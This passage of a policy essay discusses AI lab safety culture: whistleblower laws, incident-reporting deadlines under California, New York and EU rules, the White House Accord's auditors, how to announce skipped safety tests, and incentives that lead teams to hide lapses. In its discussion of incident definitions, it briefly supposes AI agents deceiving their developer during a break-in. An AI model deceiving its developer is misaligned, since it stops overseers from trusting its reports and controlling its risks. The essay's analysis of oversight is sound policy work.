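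Federal whistleblower protection was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to go further. They recall that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which later backed down. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) still listed whistleblower protection among the measures Congress should consider. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by December, one of them a discussion draft. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

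### What labs must report

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and assigns a new state office to oversee developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. Losing the whistleblower protections may matter less than it seems, because LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law.

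The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm.

| Rules | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
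| EU code | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The two states define an incident narrowly. The Hugging Face break-in killed and injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU code explicitly covers cyberattacks. It also asks companies to analyse an incident's root cause and report any related pattern of near misses, which could reveal a habit of skipping checks. But none of the three sets of rules requires a report when a team repeatedly skips tests and no incident follows.

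From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both summaries combine the cases and remove identifying details. If engineers read only that labs had twelve serious incidents, they would learn that failures are common but not whether anyone fixed them. In the die-rolling experiment, news of other people's lying made lying spread, and a count of incidents could spread corner-cutting in the same way. A count of employees' reports might do the opposite, because engineers would learn from it that people at other labs had objected. The state could reduce the risk by describing what labs corrected after each kind of incident, as far as confidentiality allows.

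### Surveys and vague promises

The EU code is the only one of these texts that deals directly with safety culture. Companies that sign it commit to making clear who is responsible for serious risks, giving those people enough resources and promoting "a healthy risk culture". The code gives examples of what such a culture looks like:

- leaders explain the safety framework to staff, who can challenge decisions;
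- pay and other incentives discourage excessive risk-taking;
- the people who assess risks have enough independence;
- staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so;
- people use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.

Changing incentives has the best experimental support. In the dice experiment, pairs lied far less often when one of the two players got fixed pay. The survey is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because staff who feel comfortable raising concerns may still expect someone else to report the blank rows.

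A staff survey would be more useful if it asked about events, such as whether the employee has seen anyone skip a required safety step in the past three months, whether they reported it, and what happened. It could also ask what share of colleagues they think would skip a test before a deadline, and whether they would disapprove. Comparing the answers might show that nearly everyone disapproves of half-finished testing but thinks everyone else accepts it. In that case, publishing the result could help.

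Any of these measures can become a formality. For example, a manager whose department needs a good survey score has a reason to coach employees' answers, so someone outside the department should run the survey and see the raw responses.

The American laws create a similar problem with the frameworks themselves, because they penalize precise promises more than vague ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and New York will be able to impose up to $3 million for repeated violations. A violation is clear when a lab has promised twenty tests and runs fewer, but hard to establish when it has promised only "appropriate testing." Both laws require a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework, which makes it harder to loosen a precise rule quietly but does nothing about a framework that was vague from the start.

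Vague promises also weaken colleagues' influence on each other. If nobody can say how many tests the lab requires, a team that reports ten results doesn't appear to be breaking a rule, and neighbouring teams have nothing to object to.

### An auditor by New Year's Eve

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to four further layers of checks in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

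The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with federal officials on 3 December. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the controls by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by then. The commitments remain voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before any auditing has begun.

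The board committee is the most promising part for preventing drift, because if the auditor reports to it directly, managers can't reduce the findings to a reassuring page before the committee sees them. Reviewers at each layer could also become careless by relying on the others to catch problems, as Sagan warned about extra guards. An auditor who reruns a few tests would therefore add much more than one who reads the same results page as everyone else.

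The auditor's independence is the weak point, because the lab chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who holds up a launch over ten blank rows might expect to lose next year's contract. Private car inspection stations had a similar incentive to be lenient, to keep their customers.

The EU code requires independent outsiders to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An auditor that earns most of its income from one lab would fail that test. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants audits to be mandatory as well as independent. Without a law, the six companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. An auditor would then have less to fear from displeasing a lab, although it would still depend on the lab for access to models and records.

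### What labs can do themselves

A lab can make speaking up safer without waiting for a law. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), so departing staff no longer have to promise not to criticize it. The institute knew of no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic between its summer and November 2025 assessments. That could mean staff had nothing serious to report, the internal channel dealt with their complaints, or they were afraid to speak up.

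Publishing a whistleblowing policy, as the EU code suggests, shows employees and outsiders what the company has promised. Publishing cases where the company broke its own rules, as Anthropic did in 2024, goes further because it shows staff what happens after somebody finds a lapse.

Labs can also name an officer who is responsible for each release, so that nobody waits for somebody else to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has a similar role in approving risk reports. Such an officer would protect the tests best if they could hold a launch on their own.

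### Two ways to announce a lapse

Suppose the lab's leaders have found that a team skipped a required test, and they want to tell the rest of the staff. They could write either of these messages:

- "Many teams skip this test. Please remember that it is required."
- "One team skipped this test. We held its launch until the team had run it."

The experiments suggest the first is the worse choice, though the reasons differ between teams. It might still appeal because it blames nobody and makes the problem sound urgent.

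| Who reads it | Likely effect of "Many teams skip this test" | Likely effect of "We held its launch" |
|---|---|---|
| A team that always runs the test | It learns that it does more than others, and may do less | It learns that its own practice is normal |
| A team that has quietly skipped the test | It learns that it has company and that nobody stopped the others | It learns that it is an exception and that its next launch could be late |
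| A team deciding this week | It takes skipping as a normal choice | It expects disapproval and a delay |

The prediction for the careful team comes from the study of households' electricity use, and the die-rolling experiment is the closest guide for the other two. The reminder at the end probably doesn't help much, for the same reason that a sign doesn't help much in a littered alley.

The second message should work better, mainly because it describes a correction, which had more consistent effects in the littering experiments than a lone violation did. Delaying a launch is also a sacrifice for the lab, so staff have more reason to believe its leaders are serious. The experiments can suggest which message is better, but they can't show how much better it is or whether the effect would last until the next launch.

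Leaders can use the second message only if it is true. If many teams have skipped the test, engineers who can open the results page will know, and they would stop trusting leaders who wrote about one bad team. Leaders could instead write, "Eight of our last twenty releases lacked this test. We have now run it for five of them, and we will hold the next launch until we have run the other three." Few library visitors littered after seeing someone pick up a bag, even in a littered lot, which is a good reason to report the number of skipped tests along with the repair, rather than hide the number or report it alone.

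The message should probably leave out the team's name, though colleagues may guess it. If the team reported its own mistake, the leaders should say so and thank the team. Otherwise, other teams might mainly learn that admitting a gap delays a launch.

### When hiding a gap pays

Punishment can lead teams to hide their lapses, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a team has skipped a test that takes one day, and nobody has noticed. If the team admits it, its launch slips by *r* days. If it stays quiet, an auditor finds the gap with probability *p*, and the launch then slips by *P* days. A team that cares only about its schedule will admit the lapse if *r* is less than *p* × *P*.

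If the lab imposes a ten-day delay for every gap, however it learns of it, then *r* and *P* are both 10. With a 20% chance of discovery, a team that hides a gap loses two days on average, while a team that reports one loses ten. Raising the delay to twenty days doubles these losses to four and twenty, which makes teams less likely to skip the test. It also doubles the extra time a team loses by reporting a gap instead of hiding it, so the lab may have fewer lapses but hear about a smaller share of them.

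A better rule would delay a team that admits a gap only for the day it takes to run the missing test. The lab could keep the ten-day delay for teams caught hiding one. Admitting the gap would then delay a team by one day, compared with two days on average for hiding it. A team would still gain nothing by skipping the test and confessing later, because it would have to run the test anyway.

Many researchers would report a gap even if doing so left them worse off, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would hide. It still shows why American aviation is more lenient with people who report their own mistakes. In October 2026, the federal AI task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That threat would make sense if officials were also lenient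 with labs that admit problems early. California's act bases fines on the severity of the violation and has no explicit discount for a lab that reports itself.

### Trying a measure on some teams first

It will be hard to tell what the laws achieve, because they apply to all the large labs at once. The six companies also have to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, the day before the RAISE Act takes effect. If labs test more thoroughly in the spring, nobody will be able to tell whether the cause was the auditors, the new law or the memory of the Hugging Face break-in.

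A lab can learn more clearly whether a measure works by introducing it in stages. The measure could be a named officer for each launch, an automatic block on releases with blank rows, checks by another team, or a new way of announcing lapses. A lab with 24 teams, for example, could randomly divide them into four groups and start a new group every two months. Until the last group starts, the lab can compare teams that have the measure with teams still waiting for it. This comparison is essential because the waiting teams may improve just as fast, as the waiting hospital units did in England.

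Teams also talk to each other, so a waiting team may become more careful because its neighbour has a new officer. The comparison would then understate the officer's effect. Teams that share a results page should therefore start together. The lab could also get direct evidence of whether careful behaviour spreads inside an AI lab by checking whether waiting teams that work closely with a participating team improve more than those that don't.

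A lab could study how shortcuts spread by letting randomly chosen teams see how many tests other teams have completed, while the rest see only their own results. A separate group could run any missing tests before each launch, so that the lab doesn't release a half-tested model. The teams should not be able to count on that group, or they might leave the tests to it.

The results page alone would be a poor measure of success. The lab could measure:

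- the share of required tests that a team finishes before it asks for approval;
- how many attempts the model really got at each task, according to the computer logs;
- how often a repeat of a randomly chosen test gives a similar result;
- how long it takes from the moment somebody notices a gap until somebody reports it;
- how many deliberately planted gaps the reviewers find.

People outside the teams should collect these figures. The number of reports is also worth counting, but a rise may be good news if it means staff have begun to trust the reporting channel.

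A single lab might have too few teams to show reliably whether a measure works. Suppose teams complete 70% of required tests, and a new measure raises this to 90%. If every test were a separate decision, the lab would need about 60 tests with the measure and 60 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a rushed team tends to skip several tests at once. If tests within a team have a weak correlation of 0.1, twenty tests from one team provide about as much information as seven independent ones, so the lab needs about nine teams with the measure and nine without it. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs more than thirty in each group. Comparing the same teams before and after they adopt the measure would reduce these numbers somewhat.

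Several labs could reach the larger number together. The companies that signed the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on common measures and combine their results. They would have to share figures on their own skipped tests with competitors, which they may be reluctant to do.
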